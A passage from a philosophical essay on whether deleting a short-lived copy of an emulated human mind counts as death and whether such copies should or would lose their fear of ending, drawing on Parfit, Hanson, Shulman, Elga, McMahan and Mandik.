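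Hanson explains in *Philosophy Kills* how a person could get smaller. A mind has many parts, and if a surgeon cut the connection between its two halves, each would go on feeling. The parts normally synchronise, which produces a useful illusion of being singular. He suggests that two copies might also feel singular "if tightly linked". Ana and her copy have no such link, because they exchange nothing for an hour and then one sends the other a report. By the standard in Hanson's reply to Caplan, they are two minds.

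Another response is that Caplan and Hanson are both looking for a fact that doesn't exist. First Things' *The Elephant in the Room* (2009) quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who says we wrongly imagine a deep yes-or-no fact, separate from how we feel, about whether one person is the same as another. If he is right, once we know that the copy has stopped, that nobody continues from its last state, and that a very similar mind is running elsewhere, we have nothing left to discover and can only decide whether to call it a death. This counts equally against Caplan's certainty that uploading is death and against any claim to have discovered that a spur's end is not a death.

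Richard Ngo reaches a similar position in *My attitude towards death*. He thinks most people believe they survive as long as a single thread of experience continues unbroken. Duplicates seem to him strong evidence against this, because there is no fact about which of two identical copies is really him. The main alternative is to identify with any successor who is similar enough. On that view, the copy survives in Ana, provided a successor needn't develop from the copy's last state. But Ngo doesn't fully trust this reasoning, because he can't say what it would mean to expect to find himself as one of several slightly different copies about to branch off from him. Until somebody explains that, he would strongly prefer a scan that left his brain intact.

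In *What counts as death?*, Karnofsky thinks that in an important sense he stops existing at every moment and a new person replaces him. Because that person shares his memories, relationships and projects, he cares about the new person much as he cares about a friend. He wouldn't mind if someone vaporised him and made a copy elsewhere. He presents this as how things feel to him and doesn't claim to be confident that others should agree.

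On this view, the copy at 10:00 was about to be replaced anyway, so deletion takes nothing from it that it would have kept. But deletion does prevent any replacement from following. Karnofsky says in a footnote that he cares whether his future selves exist because his projects and relationships would end without them, and that he cares little about their existence for its own sake. Ana keeps the copy's projects going, so by his standards little is lost. But he adds that someone could accept the rest of his view and still care a great deal about whether those future selves exist. Deletion would matter a great deal to that person because it prevents the copy's future selves from existing.

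### An hour, a month and ten years

Hanson expects most ems to be 50 or older in subjective years, so suppose Ana is 50. A copy of her that ends after an hour has spent about 1/438,000 of its remembered life apart from her. After a month the share is about 1/600, and after ten years it is a sixth.

The hour-old copy knows something about a contract and may have been bored by it. If Parfit's test for strong connectedness applied between siblings, the copy and Ana would easily pass. In a month, the copy could make a friend, start a piece of work and promise to finish it. Ana could take over the work if the copy left good notes, but she would be a stranger to the friend. After ten years, the copy may have a different trade and a different spouse. Karnofsky says that his self of ten years ago feels like a different person, and the copy is further from Ana than that, because ten years of its life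 and ten of hers separate them. Deleting the copy then could not be described as Ana forgetting a decade, because she spent that decade doing something else.

Forgetting does not turn into dying at any particular minute, which suggests that death might come in degrees. In Moore and Gottlieb's summary, Parfit contrasts identity, which is all or nothing, with the psychological relation that matters, which can hold in degrees. Deletion affects both. It stops the copy completely, and in that sense an hour-old copy dies as fully as a ten-year-old one. It also destroys whatever no other mind contains, which is very little after an hour but most of an adult's recent life after ten years.

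Lewis and Nozick both imply that somebody dies in all three cases. They seem to be right about the hour-old copy, because it was a conscious mind and nobody continues from where it stopped. Hanson's comparison describes the deletion well from Ana's side. She loses a little, as the drinker does, but she isn't the one who was deleted.

How much is lost depends on what someone has saved as well as on the copy's age, as Hanson's remark about the last copying implies. If somebody runs a snapshot of the ten-year-old copy taken an hour before its deletion, only that hour of experience is lost. This is a rollback, and whether anybody died is as hard to say as it was for Ana at 10:00. If the snapshot is kept but never run, the decade survives only as data.

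## Would it be rational for a copy not to fear its end?

Deleting Ana's copy ends a conscious mind, but it doesn't follow that the copy should dread it, or that Ana should worry about it beforehand. At 8:59 Ana has not yet branched, and she will have a successor who carries on whatever she decides, but at 9:59 the copy has a minute left and no successor. An argument that reassures Ana may therefore be useless to the copy.

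### What Ana can expect at 8:59

Suppose Ana plans to make ten copies at 9:00. Each will review one contract for an hour and then end, while Ana stays awake for another 16 hours. Counting the continuing Ana, she will have eleven successors, ten of whom (91%) will end within the hour. Together, the successors will live through 26 waking hours, but only ten of those (38%) will be the copies'.

Ana's chance of dying by 10:00 would be 91% if she had an indivisible soul that moved at random into one of the eleven. If she goes wherever her hardware goes, it is zero, because she keeps her machine. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues that "which of them will I be?" has several possible answers only if people are separate, soul-like entities, and he thinks all the evidence is against this. On his view, Ana already knows everything there is to know, because she knows that eleven people will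 remember this minute, what each will do, and when each will stop.

Making more copies raises the percentage of Ana's successors who end early without shortening anybody's life. With no copies, she has one successor, who lives for 16 hours. With a thousand, 99.9% of her successors end by 10:00, but one still lives for 16 hours. The number of successors is therefore a poor guide to what Ana stands to lose. The number of hours is more useful for planning. If she cares equally about all her successors and can improve either the contract room or her own office, she should consider that they will spend ten hours in the contract room and 16 in her office.

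Ana has little to fear from the branching itself. Speaks (2018), in *Personal identity and division*, illustrates this with a patient whom surgeons can save only by transplanting half of the brain into a new body. Each half has a 60% chance of taking. If the surgeons transplant both halves into separate bodies, the chance that at least one takes is 84%. But if survival can't branch, the patient ceases to exist when both halves take, so the chance of surviving is 60% with one transplant and 48% with two. A patient who cared only about identity should therefore ask the surgeons to discard one half, but hardly anyone would.

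Ana still has to care about what happens after 9:00. If her relation to each successor is as good as ordinary survival, a copy's terrified last minute should matter to her as much as a terrified minute of her own. With ten copies there might be ten such minutes. Her decision therefore depends partly on whether the copies will be afraid.

### Waking up unsure which one you are

Unlike Ana, the successors could be unsure of their own roles just after 9:00. Suppose all eleven find themselves in identical rooms and learn their roles a minute later. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, the philosopher Adam Elga argues that if you know several people in your world are in states that feel exactly like yours, you should be equally confident of being each of them. On this principle, each of the eleven should be 10/11 confident that she is a copy with less than an hour to live.

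Elga's argument uses a man called Al. Researchers duplicate Al in his sleep, and both men wake up in indistinguishable states. The researchers also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads and no effect on the duplication. The argument has three premises:

- When Al wakes, he should give heads a probability of 10%.
- If he learned that he was Al, he should still give heads 10%, because the toss had nothing to do with who he is.
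- If he learned that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, he should still give heads 10%.

The last two premises imply that "tails and Al" is as likely as "tails and duplicate". Tails has a probability of 90%, so each gets 45%. "Heads and Al" must be 5%, because 5 is a tenth of 5 + 45, and the remaining 5% goes to "heads and duplicate". Al should therefore be 50% confident that he is Al. Applying the same reasoning to each pair among Ana's eleven successors gives each successor a probability of 1/11.

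The last premise is the controversial one. To defend it, Elga supposes that the researchers use the coin to decide who wakes. If it lands heads, Al wakes and the duplicate stays in a coma, and if it lands tails, the reverse happens. Whoever wakes seems to have learned nothing about the coin, so he should still give heads 10%. A critic can answer that this is true only if the person who wakes has no more reason to think he is Al than to think he is the duplicate, which is what Elga was trying to prove. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects that such principles usually confuse risk with uncertainty and tend to produce incoherent results in some paradoxical cases. If he is right, Ana's successors may not know what odds to give.

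Their memories wouldn't help them. Suppose that Ana has made copies on 250 working days and has found each time that she was the original. All eleven successors remember this, but ten of them are about to find out that they are copies. None of them remembers finding this out before, because nobody who did left any successors. A commenter on *Your transhuman copy is of questionable value to your meat self*, a forum post by Usul, describes a similar effect for uploading, where the version of him who always gets up from the scanner's couch will go on expecting to do so.

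The number of hours would matter if the successors also lost track of time. Elga considers a man who wakes at 1:00, forgets doing so, and wakes again at 2:00, and argues that on waking he should think the two times equally likely. If each of the 26 hours began with such a waking, ten of the 26 indistinguishable wakings would be in copies. A successor should then be only 10/26 confident that she is a copy.

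Such uncertainty can affect what it is rational to do. In the title example of Elga's paper, Dr. Evil learns that his enemies have made a duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should take seriously the possibility that he is the duplicate, and should surrender if his plans aren't worth the risk of torture. Similarly, if Ana's successors could vote during their uncertain minute on whether copies should get retirement, even a selfish one would have reason to vote yes. But the principle applies only while they can't tell who they are. Ana at 8:59 knows that she is the woman making the decision, and the copy at 9:59 knows that it is the copy because it has spent an hour with the contract.

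### The Branch-Line case

The copy's position at 9:59 resembles that of the man in Parfit's Branch-Line case. The man steps into a teletransporter to go to Mars, but a new type of scanner leaves him alive on Earth with a damaged heart that will kill him within days. He can talk over an intercom to his replica, who is already on Mars. In the version in *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, the replica promises to look after the man's children and finish his book. The man recently offered a dying friend the same sort of comfort, and he now discovers "how unconsoling these thoughts are". Ana's copy is in the dying man's position, and Ana is in the replica's. Unlike the dying man, Ana's copy isn't the original, but this makes no difference to Parfit's argument, because both branches continue from the same earlier person.

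Parfit nevertheless claims that the man's prospect is about as good as ordinary survival, because he thinks our concern for our own future should follow psychological continuity rather than identity. But the replica continues from the man as he was that morning, before the scan, not as he is now. Parfit offers two comparisons to show that this gap matters little.

One comparison involves sleeping pills that erase the memory of the last half hour before sleep. During that half hour, the person who has taken the pill is on a branch that is about to end, because whoever wakes up will remember none of it. Parfit had taken such pills, and once found a letter under his razor that he had no memory of writing. In the other comparison, a student in a physics exam disconnects the two halves of his brain for ten minutes, works on a different calculation with each, and then reunites them. For those ten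 minutes he has two streams of consciousness, and neither is aware of the other's thoughts.

The length of the overlap matters to Parfit. If the replica had lived its own life for forty years, its survival would be better than ordinary death but not nearly as good as ordinary survival. If the two had separated ten minutes ago, it would be about as good. An hour is much closer to ten minutes, so he would presumably tell Ana's copy not to worry much. To follow this advice, the copy would have to direct its concern back along its own branch to 9:00 and then forward along Ana's. Parfit admits that this would be difficult and is one of the cases where his view is hardest to believe.

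Neither comparison fully fits the copy. The person who took the pill wakes up with the same brain, as Hanson's drinker does, and the student ends the exam remembering both calculations, but nobody will continue the copy or merge it with Ana. Parfit shows that an ending branch and an overlap are each tolerable in his examples, but the copy has both at once.

Parfit's general principle doesn't settle the matter either, since by his own definition no psychological continuity runs from the copy at 9:59 to Ana at 10:01. Karnofsky, who holds a similar view of identity, says Parfit seems to equivocate in these pages about how much continuity matters. Ana does have the copy's character, its plans and its memories up to 9:00. If the copy cares about its future because it wants somebody like that to carry on, Ana's survival is enough, but not if it wants its present thoughts to lead to further thoughts.

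The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, denies that a replica gives anyone a reason for egoistic concern, the special concern people have for their own future. He thinks this concern depends on the same working brain continuing. If someone destroyed him painlessly and a perfect replica took his place, he might care about the replica, but not in the way he cares about himself. Usul makes the same point in a forum post that compares having a backup to life insurance, which may look after your loved ones but doesn't benefit you.

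Read (2015), in *The Tale Parfit Tells*, uses *The Prestige*, Christopher Priest's novel and the Nolan brothers' film of it, to challenge the moral of the Branch-Line case. In the film, a machine duplicates a magician at each performance, and one of the two men drowns under the stage while the other takes the applause. It is hard to believe that the drowning man loses almost nothing. But drowning is slow and terrifying, which may explain some of that reaction.

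Parfit (1987), in *A Response*, distinguishes direct concern, such as the dread of pain and death, from derivative concern, such as wanting to stay active to achieve an ambition or protect someone we love. Ana can take care of most of the copy's derivative concerns. To weaken direct concern, Parfit draws a further conclusion from his claim that being destroyed and replicated is as good as ordinary survival, which is that ordinary survival is no better than being destroyed and replicated. On this view, the copy can't lose the deep tie we imagine between ourselves today and ourselves tomorrow, because that tie never existed.

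This argument gives Ana less reason to care about her own future, but the copy still has no future. Moore and Gottlieb distinguish a moderate conclusion from an extreme one. On the extreme view, nothing justifies special concern for ourselves. The copy's fear would then be groundless, but so would Ana's fear of a hardware failure, or anyone's fear of tomorrow's toothache. On the moderate view, psychological continuity justifies special concern, and the copy's continuity is about to end. In *Personal Identity and Rationality*, Parfit (1982) quotes an opponent who thinks that continuity has no value in itself. Parfit answers that without memory and intention we couldn't act, plan or even think. That is a good reason to value continuity, but it doesn't comfort a mind that is about to lose it.

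The fact that almost everybody fears death doesn't show that the fear is rational. Moore and Gottlieb quote Parfit's point that evolution would have given us special concern for our own future whether or not that concern was justified, because animals without it would have been more likely to die before they reproduced. The evolutionary explanation doesn't show that the concern is a mistake either.

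### How much the copy loses

Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because everything good or bad for us lies in sensation and death is the absence of sensation. Deletion fits his argument better than most human deaths do, since it can be instant and painless. But the argument applies equally to the person who was copied, so it gives the copy no special reason not to fear its end.

Thomas Nagel's essay "Death" (1970) gives the standard reply, the deprivation account. On this account, death is bad because of the good life it takes away, even though being dead doesn't feel like anything. Nagel observed that people who hate the thought of death don't usually mind being unconscious, unless they lose a lot of waking time. The copy could likewise be calm about an hour in storage if somebody was going to restart it.

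McMahan thinks the simplest version of this account gives the wrong answer about the very young. If we measure the loss only by the life that would have followed, the worst time to die is just after beginning to exist, and a foetus loses more than a young adult. He therefore makes the strength of an interest in a future benefit depend on both the size of the benefit and how strongly memory, character and continuing consciousness will connect the person now with the person who would enjoy it later.

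To see the difference, suppose that the copy would have had ten subjective years of pleasant retirement if Ana's system hadn't deleted it, and that each year is worth one unit of well-being. On the simple account, the copy loses 10 units. For McMahan's account, suppose that the strength of the connection is 1 in the first year and falls by 0.1 each year, and multiply each year's benefit by that strength. The copy then loses

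1 + 0.9 + 0.8 + … + 0.1 = 5.5 units.

A foetus with a connection of only 0.05 to each of those years would lose half a unit. The numbers are invented, and McMahan doesn't commit himself to simple multiplication.

The copy has been a separate mind for only an hour, but its newness doesn't reduce its loss as the foetus's does. It started with the memories and plans of a 50-year-old lawyer, so its connection to its own next year is about as strong as Ana's is to hers. The copy would have less to lose if McMahan's requirement of the same working brain meant the same hardware. Moving to a slower machine would then cut its connection to its retired self, and it would have no stake in retirement. An em who had often changed machines would find that hard to believe.

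Even on Parfit's view, the copy has something to regret. He might reply that Ana will have ten more years anyway, and that the copy should care about those. But he also says that dividing could be better than ordinary survival, because there would be twice as many years to live. If the second life is a gain, then ending one of the branches takes that gain away.

The figure of 5.5 units depends on what would have happened without the deletion. If the lease on the copy's hardware ran out at 11:00 whatever Ana did, deleting the copy at 10:00 would deprive it of an hour, worth about 0.0001 units. McMahan (1988), in *Death and the Value of Life*, discusses the difficulty that the deprivation account has with deaths like this, where something else would soon have ended the life anyway. Ana can say that deletion took only an hour, and the owner of the hardware can say that the copy was already gone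 by 11:00, even though together they have deprived it of ten years.

Ana might instead compare the copy's hour of life with never existing, since she would never have made a copy that she had to support for ten years. By that comparison the copy loses nothing, and if the hour was pleasant it has something to be glad about. But it would be wrong to say that Ana made the copy better off. As McMahan points out, causing someone to exist can be good for them but not better for them, because if they had never existed, there would have been nobody to be worse off.

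The comparison with never existing helps Ana decide at 8:59 whether to make the copy. By 9:59 the copy exists, and the only question left is whether it continues. Fear is about what may still happen, so the copy should compare its deletion with the future it could still have. That future might well be long, since Hanson thinks slow retirement would be very cheap.

If nobody could keep the copy running, the case for distress is weaker. Under the heading "Death Is Bad, but So What?", the philosopher Kai Draper warns against the common mistake of assuming that if death is bad by comparison, it must give us much to be upset about. A woman who doesn't inherit a stranger's fortune is worse off than if she had inherited it, but she has no reason to grieve. The copy might think of its missing ten years in the same way. But a patient with an incurable illness has no prospect of another ten years either,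 and few people would call her grief unreasonable.

In *My attitude towards death*, Ngo separates fearing death from loving life because they feel very different to him. The deprivation account mainly supports loving life. It gives a copy that could have retired a good reason to want retirement and regret missing it, but it doesn't show that the copy should also be terrified.

### Accepting the end for other reasons

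The copy could reasonably accept its end even if it believed that it was about to die and that dying was bad for it. Shulman gives the example of a soldier who is willing to die for her country. He thinks she might be willing to do so a hundred million times, provided other copies could take up her projects and commitments. She needn't believe that she survives in those copies. If Ana's copy is loyal to its clan in this way, it can accept deletion for the sake of the clan's success.

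The copy has another reason to accept its end if Ana can carry on its unfinished projects, though this applies to some projects more than others. McMahan (1992), in *Preferences, Death, and Killing*, considers the view, which he finds suggested in Bernard Williams, that death is bad because it frustrates the victim's desires. Ana can fulfil the copy's desire for its client to get good advice, but not its desire to see its daughter again. A copy will also find it easier to accept its end if it wants a book to exist than if it wants to write the book itself. Parfit imagines an objector with the second kind of desire, who insists that his ambition is to be a successful novelist himself, so another person's success can't fulfil it.

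A copy that cares impartially about everybody's good could also accept its end. Shulman suggests that a consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, might approve of replacing one em with another who would do more good. Ngo notes that utilitarians don't object to death for its own sake if new people with equal welfare replace the dead. But an impartial copy must count its own lost years too. If Ana's system deletes it and leaves the hardware idle, nobody replaces the copy, and an impartial judge would object.

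Copies with a shared cause have another reason to accept deletion, because their loyalties could drift in the way Shulman wants to prevent in guards. "Superorganism" is his term for a group of related ems who are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Its members could agree to be deleted after a limited time so that they never come to oppose those aims. A copy that cares more about the aims than about itself might then see its future self as a threat to them.

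These reasons show that accepting deletion can be rational, but not that the copy has nothing to fear, just as the soldier may be right to go and still have reason to be afraid.

Shulman also argues that ems who start out caring only about their own future selves would have reason to create copies who care about each other. Suppose that A will become B and C, and cares equally about both. B will have a chance to give up one unit of well-being so that C gains three. If B cares only about itself, it will refuse. If it cares about C as much as about itself, it will agree, and the two will have two more units in total. The same is true when C can help B. A therefore gets more of what it wants if each cares about the other as much as about itself, even though A had no concern for its own copy-siblings. Shulman expects ems to use training to make their copies care about each other.

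The argument gives A a reason to shape B, but it doesn't give B a reason to care about C if the shaping fails. It also doesn't always favour deletion. If B would lose 5.5 units by being deleted and C would save only the small expense of B's retirement, equal concern probably requires C to fund the retirement. If Ana and the copy each cared about the other as much as about themselves, both would accept deletion when Ana's gain was larger than the copy's loss, and both would keep the copy running when its loss was larger.

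### When the copy changes its mind

Ana may approve of the whole plan at 8:59 and have a copy that rejects it at 9:59. Parfit describes a similar problem for a man torn between an unpleasant duty and a tempting desire. The man can't divide and leave the duty to one of the resulting people, because that person will be torn in the same way and ask why he should be the one to do it. The copy ate the same breakfast and made the same plan as Ana, so it can likewise ask why it should be the one to end.

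The copy needn't be irrational or weak-willed to change its mind. At 8:59, "I" referred to Ana, who would have a long-lived successor and gain a finished report, but at 9:59 the copy uses "I" for someone who will get neither. Its values may be the same as Ana's when she made the plan, and it may have learned only which of the two it is. The options have also changed, because Ana chose between a short-lived copy and no copy, while the copy wants to choose between ending and going on.

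If Ana and the copy both weigh everyone's good equally, they will agree on whether the copy should be deleted. Before 9:00, Ana will count the copy's lost future at its full value and plan a deletion only if the benefits to others are greater. The copy will do the same calculation at 9:59 and get the same answer. The conflict arises when each cares mostly about her own future, because after 9:00 they have different futures.

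Ana could prevent a refusal by setting a timer that the copy can't stop, but this would give the copy no new reason to think that its end is harmless. If resistance is useless and fear will spoil its last minute, the copy has a practical reason to calm down. A prisoner on the way to execution has the same reason, but that doesn't show that the prisoner has nothing to fear.

Alternatively, Ana could train herself before she branches, so that every copy starts out caring about the clan as much as about itself. The copy would then accept its end because of its own values. This acceptance is rational if rationality requires only that we act well by our own values. But if there are facts about what we have reason to fear, training can't change them. Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that irrationality can be an advantage. For instance, threats don't work on someone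 who can't respond to them sensibly. Ana's training may similarly be useful without making the copy's attitude correct. Ngo raises the same doubt about people who lose their fear of death by rethinking what a self is. He can't tell whether they have corrected a mistake or mainly changed their values.

Some philosophers think that a good plan can itself give you a reason to carry it out. David Gauthier argued in the 1990s that it is rational to keep to a plan if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never adopted it. Suppose a driver rescues you from a desert because you sincerely promise to pay in town. Being rescued and paying leaves you better off than staying in the desert, so on Gauthier's view you should pay, even though once you are in town you could leave without paying.

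It is unclear whether the copy passes this test. Without the plan it would never have existed, so it can't be better off than it would have been. The rescued traveller also gets the ride before paying for it, whereas the copy gives up its future for a report that Ana will use. The copy remembers making the plan, but whether that obliges it to go through with it is a question about consent. The earlier commitment adds little to what the copy has reason to want. A copy that cares about Ana as much as about itself can accept a worthwhile deletion without having committed to it, and for a copy that cares mainly about its own future, the commitment is only a way of enforcing the deletion.

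## Would emulated minds in fact lose the fear?

Whether copies would fear their end is a separate question from whether they should. Ems might lose the fear even if it was rational, or keep it even if their philosophers agreed it was a mistake. Hanson expects competition to fill the em economy with copies of the few people who mind deletion least, and his prediction doesn't require ems to accept any theory of identity.

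### How quickly the calm would take over

Candidates for scanning differ in how they feel about making copies and ending them, and a new copy starts with the same attitude as the em it came from. Ems who accept short-lived copies can do the same work for less money, so they can afford to run more copies. Their attitude therefore becomes more common, even if no em changes its mind.

In 1994, Hanson explained why this kind of evolution would happen much faster among uploads than among humans. He mentions the Hutterites, an American religious group who averaged nine children per family for a century. A couple with nine children multiplies its numbers by 4.5 in a generation, but that takes decades, and children can reject their parents' values. Hanson thinks the world now changes too fast for human evolution of this kind to keep up. An upload's copy needs no upbringing and can start work as soon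 as somebody pays for its hardware.

A small example shows the possible speed. Suppose that Ana's clan refuses 5% of the requests it gets for spurs, and a rival clan of equally good lawyers refuses 50%. When a clan refuses, a lasting worker does the job. On the earlier figures, an hour's work costs c from a spur and 2.33c from a lasting worker, so a clan with refusal rate r pays an average of

c × (1 + 1.33r)

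for each hour of work. That is 1.07c for Ana's clan and 1.67c for its rival. Suppose also that each clan spends everything it earns on running more copies, and that both pay their bills and collect their fees once a month. Whatever the price of legal work, a dollar buys Ana's clan 1.56 times as many hours to sell as it buys the rival. The ratio of the clans' budgets therefore grows by a factor of 1.56 every month. The table shows how Ana's clan would fare if it started with 1% of their combined budget, and how it would fare against a rival that refused only 10% of requests.

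| Months | Share of Ana's clan if the rival refuses 50% | Share of Ana's clan if the rival refuses 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 9% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 47% | 1.8% |
| 15 | 89% | 2.4% |
| 20 | 99% | 3.3% |

Against the less reluctant rival, Ana's clan would need more than six years to reach half. If the em era lasts only a year or two, selection might remove strong reluctance but barely reduce mild reluctance. If the clans settled their accounts every week, the same changes would take weeks instead of months. The changes would take longer if the clans spent part of their earnings on leisure, or if a clan had a rare skill and could pass its higher costs on to customers.

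In this example, selection acts on refusals, not fear. A terrified copy that works well until the end costs no more than a calm one. Fear raises costs only if it interferes with the work. If a frightened copy can't concentrate for the last ten minutes of its hour, each hour of useful work costs 1.2c. A clan of calm copies that started with 1% of the combined budget would then take about 25 months to overtake a clan of frightened ones. An employer might get the same result sooner by not letting copies see a clock.

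Spurs also leave no copies of themselves, whether they are calm or frantic. Their attitudes spread only because Ana shares them and goes on to make more spurs, much as worker ants pass on their traits through a queen who carries the same genes. Selection therefore acts most directly on Ana's willingness to make the copy at 8:59. It acts on the copy's feelings at 9:59 only if they affect the work, the copy's obedience or Ana's decision.

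### What exactly would spread?

Hanson argued in 1994 that extreme values would spread among uploads. He expects falling wages to favour capable people who value life even when it is hard, until the values of the few initial uploads willing to work for the lowest pay dominate. Investors would speed this up by looking for candidates with "extreme and pliable values", who would be most likely to repay a loan. Hanson adds that someone might also try changing uploads' values with the equivalent of drugs, or even torture, and rerun each experiment from the same starting point. He doesn't advocate this, and he suspects that ordinary human values vary enough to make it unnecessary.

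Hanson applies the argument to death through the gamble in which a copy will probably run out of money and lose its hardware. If one such copy in ten earns back twenty times its cost, a clan that makes many of them will roughly double its money on average, while one that can't bear to see nine out of ten evicted will miss the opportunity. He therefore expects evolution to favour ems who think of the loss as like forgetting a party.

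But a clan that staked everything on one such gamble would be wiped out nine times in ten. Hanson expects uploads who copy themselves recklessly to become more numerous for a while and then lose out. So selection should produce ems who are calm about losing one copy and very careful not to lose them all. Hanson makes a similar distinction in his book, in a passage quoted in Reason's review, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*. Erasing every copy of a trained em might be a great loss, he writes, but deleting one copy made a few hours ago could usually seem a rather small one.

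Shulman argues that a willingness to be deleted for a group's shared aims would spread among ems, whatever its source. One em may believe that it survives in its copy-siblings, while another expects to die and accepts this as a soldier might. Both free their hardware on time, so competition favors them equally. Shulman expects employers to begin selecting before anyone makes a copy, by choosing whom to scan based on a mixture of productivity, views on identity and values.

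Shulman also considers competition between countries. He imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first but certain to lose 90% of its own inhabitants in the retaliation. Inhabitants who care mainly about themselves would each see a first strike as a 90% chance of their own death. A superorganism would regard the losses as no worse than everyday deletion, and could replace them with new copies as it built more hardware. A country of such ems could therefore threaten its neighbours more credibly, even if the neighbours' citizens had good reasons for refusing deletion.

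In *Metaphysical Daring as a Posthuman Survival Strategy* (2015), the philosopher Pete Mandik argues that belief in surviving through copies would spread. Metaphysically daring people bet that they will survive a procedure such as destructive uploading, although they can't know that they will. Mandik thinks the arguments for and against survival are about equally good, so he looks for an approach that doesn't depend on settling them. Someone who believes she can survive through backups stores many of them in different places, and anyone restored from one shares her belief and makes more. Someone who thinks a backup would be a different person makes none, so a single accident can kill him and leave no copy that shares his view.

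Some philosophers deny that an upload would have beliefs. Mandik wants his argument to work even if they are right, so he uses the term "quasi-beliefs" for states that cause speech and action the way beliefs do, whether or not they are real beliefs. An upload of Mary would inherit her quasi-beliefs by definition.

More daring ems also need less storage. Jane thinks she can survive only if a backup records her brain down to the molecule, but Mary accepts less detail and can fit more backups into the same memory. Mandik cites an estimate of 10^15 bits for a human brain and another writer's suggestion that 8 × 10^12 bits could hold someone's mannerisms, recollections, beliefs and values. An em who accepted the smaller figure could store 125 times as many backups as one who insisted on the larger. Competition would therefore favour ems who accept less and less detailed copies as themselves, even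 if the copies eventually stopped preserving anyone.

Mandik takes the idea from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997), in which biological humans refuse to be uploaded because they don't think they would survive it. Radiation from colliding neutron stars then kills them all. Nobody is left to disagree with the uploaded characters, but that isn't evidence about who was right. Likewise, if ems became calm about deletion because the anxious ones couldn't compete, their calm wouldn't be evidence that deletion is harmless.

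Mandik asks separately whether the success of the belief gives anyone a reason to hold it. He compares daring people to those who care about their descendants, adopted children, intellectual work or a winning team, and concludes that the daring people's values are at least intelligible. The comparison supports wanting uploads to flourish, but a parent who wants her children to flourish doesn't usually believe that she will be them.

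The argument also fits spurs less well than backups. Anyone restored from Mary's backup is her descendant, but Ana is only a copy-sibling of her spur. An em could be as willing as Mary to take risks when it has a backup and still refuse to be a spur.

### Would contracts be enough?

Hanson agrees with Shulman that competition would select for ems who accept short lives, but he thinks this would take much less selection than producing devotion to a superorganism. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he argues that property rights, contracts and trade could secure most of the gains that Shulman attributes to superorganisms. He gives the example of farmers, who have long faced starvation if their land didn't yield enough. More efficient farmers often displaced them, and none of this required shared values. Similarly, an em could agree before being copied that the copy will start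 with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay to live. Hanson writes that competition would favour ems who agree to such terms calmly.

Hanson also thinks shared values are expensive. Small teams and families achieve them to some extent, but nations much less so. When parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may drift apart, and finding and correcting the differences costs money. Shulman would prevent drift by regularly replacing every worker with a fresh copy of one central em, but that em couldn't absorb what its copies had learned in different jobs. The em who was best on average might be much worse at each job than a specialist. Evolution has already fitted our minds for loyal teams, so Hanson suspects pushing them further in that direction would make them less agile.

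Shulman's case is strongest where courts can't enforce an agreement. A pirate who steals a copy of a trained em won't respect the contract under which its clan made it, and rival governments may share no court. Hanson answers that ems would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from other clans, and that applying the same rules within a clan would cost little more. This seems right for ordinary spurs, because a timer on rented hardware can enforce Ana's agreement for almost nothing, whatever the copy feels about its clan.

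If Hanson is right about contracts, the prediction that ems will lose their fear becomes weaker. The farmers he mentions accepted the rules of property but still feared starving. Ems selected for signing such contracts might likewise keep to the terms and still be frightened when their time ran out. Hanson's picture of ems who see the end of a spur as like forgetting a party therefore requires more selection than his contracts do. That selection would probably have to happen because frightened ems work less well, or because originals refuse to make copies they expect to suffer.

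### Copies that resist

The reviewer at Reason doubts that copies and spurs would accept being ended, and calls this "a huge potential source of conflict". The reviewer concedes that rebels would have little chance, because their originals would give them only as much energy and computing time as their tasks required. That protects a clan well against any one spur but less well against all of them. If a clan runs a million spurs a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of escaping, it can expect about one escape a day. An escaped copy that found hardware and copied itself would also pass on its resistance, so selection would then favor resistance over acceptance. How much this mattered would depend on computer security. In 1994, Hanson already expected that illicit copying of uploads might be a big problem.

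Bryan Caplan accepts that selection would be strong but thinks it would act on a more general trait, docility. On Econlib in 2016, he asked why ems wouldn't mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, whom he describes as humble workaholics with little personal life who serve their employers without complaint, and concluded that ems would be "heavily selected for docility". Docility would be useful to employers in every job, whereas calm about deletion helps only with short-lived copies, so investors might well look for docility first. A docile copy would stop when its employer told it to, but it might still dread deletion, since obeying doesn't require any particular view of death.

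Caplan also asks why employers wouldn't motivate ems with threats of pain or sudden death, and notes that even Stalin's nuclear scientists worked in fear of execution. He quotes Hanson's answer that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use pain, so it is probably a poor motivator. Caplan replies that free workers would quit if employers hurt them, and that slave systems used pain readily. If he is right, some employers would want their workers to keep the fear of death. They couldn't motivate a spur by threatening to end it, since it was going to end anyway, but they could threaten its original, and the spur would inherit the original's fear.

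Deletion involves no falling, choking or pain, so it doesn't set off the body's usual alarms. The copy is frightened by the thought of ending, and that fear might be easier to change than a reflex. But Ana can't get used to deletion through repeated exposure, because no copy that reaches 10:00 passes the experience on. Copying alone also doesn't create new kinds of people. If engineers scan about a thousand humans and can make only limited adjustments, they must mostly select from attitudes those humans already have. They could choose the least frightened, but whether any would be calm at 9:59 depends on how widely living humans differ.

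### Monks who deny the self

Many Buddhists already believe that no self persists even from one moment to the next, and Buddhist teachers say that understanding this should remove the fear of death. Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) tested this claim in *Death and the Self* by comparing Tibetan Buddhists from monasteries in India with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus in India, and Christian and nonreligious Americans.

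The monastics' answers fitted the doctrine. The researchers asked 520 people to rate, from 0 to 100, how similar their character, values and ambitions would be after a week, a year and five years. Americans averaged 78.7 and monastic Tibetans 6.1. All 60 monastics answered zero for five years ahead. They rated their belief in an unchanging core self at 1.71 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.45 for the Americans. About 95% of the monastics said they coped with the prospect of death by reflecting that no self stays the same anyway.

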